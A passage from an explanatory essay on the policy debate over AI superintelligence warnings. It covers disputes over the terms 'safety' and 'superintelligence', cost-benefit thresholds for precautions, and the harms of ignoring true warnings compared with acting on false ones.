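The effects of these disputes on wording are easier to see. The Dossier criticises the words "alignment", "risk" and "safety" for making people imagine a sentient machine before anyone has argued for one. That goes too far, since a program can fail to do what its owners want without being sentient. But O'Shaughnessy made a similar point when he objected to Britain organising its 2023 summit around "safety" rather than privacy, work or human rights.

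The word "superintelligence" became ambiguous. President Trump began using it for AI in general, and The Dossier writes "SI" throughout. Common Dreams had to explain that Wang was not using the word in the president's sense. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit machines far beyond the best humans, but anyone who uses the word as Trump does could mistake the bill for a ban on every chatbot.

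Trump opposed such limits. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) reports that he called the AI apocalypse a "hoax" and said that America needed only a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" to regulate the technology. The Associated Press reported that he promised at the end of September never to "stifle" AI. He and six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's posts but also after the attack on Hugging Face, so we can't tell how much either contributed.

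### Two ways to be wrong

Governments can ignore a true warning or act on a false one. Price argues that people should take even an unlikely warning seriously when the possible damage is very large. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price thinks a technology that threatens everyone should be at least that safe. Yet in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human-level AI causing outcomes like human extinction at 5 per cent.

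Suppose some precautions cost $100 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $50 trillion. On average, they are worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2 per cent ($100 billion divided by $50 trillion). If the precautions had only a 1 in 10 chance of working, that threshold would rise tenfold to 2 per cent. Extinction has no agreed monetary value, but a higher value would lower both thresholds.

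The case for acting depends on the precaution as well as the danger, and Price's rule leaves open which precaution to take. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", and someone who feared a Chinese superintelligence could use the same rule to argue for building an American one first.

Different policy mistakes would harm different people. O'Shaughnessy expects that small companies and open-source developers would suffer most if governments required licences to guard against a danger that didn't exist. A pause in AI development might also delay medicines that sick people need now.

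Believing false promises about AI can also harm people. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) describes people who want to put money into AI instead of problems like climate change because they expect a superintelligence to solve those problems soon. If it didn't arrive, a country that had followed their advice would already have cut spending on clean energy and schools, and poorer people would be hurt most. If warnings about superintelligence were true and governments ignored them, everyone would be harmed, including people who had never used AI or owned shares in AI companies.

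When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether the warnings were exaggerated or people prevented it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* compares talk of superintelligence with the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, which made a repairable fault seem beyond human control. But programmers had spent years repairing the fault, so the quiet New Year doesn't show that the warnings were false.

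People can also ignore a true warning that hardly anyone calls hype. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing would cost a dollar or two per person per year in most countries. Governments did little before Covid and, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, have since funded only a fraction of what is needed. Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction from AI, but they agree with many of the forecasters that governments should spend much more on defences against pandemics and cyberattacks.
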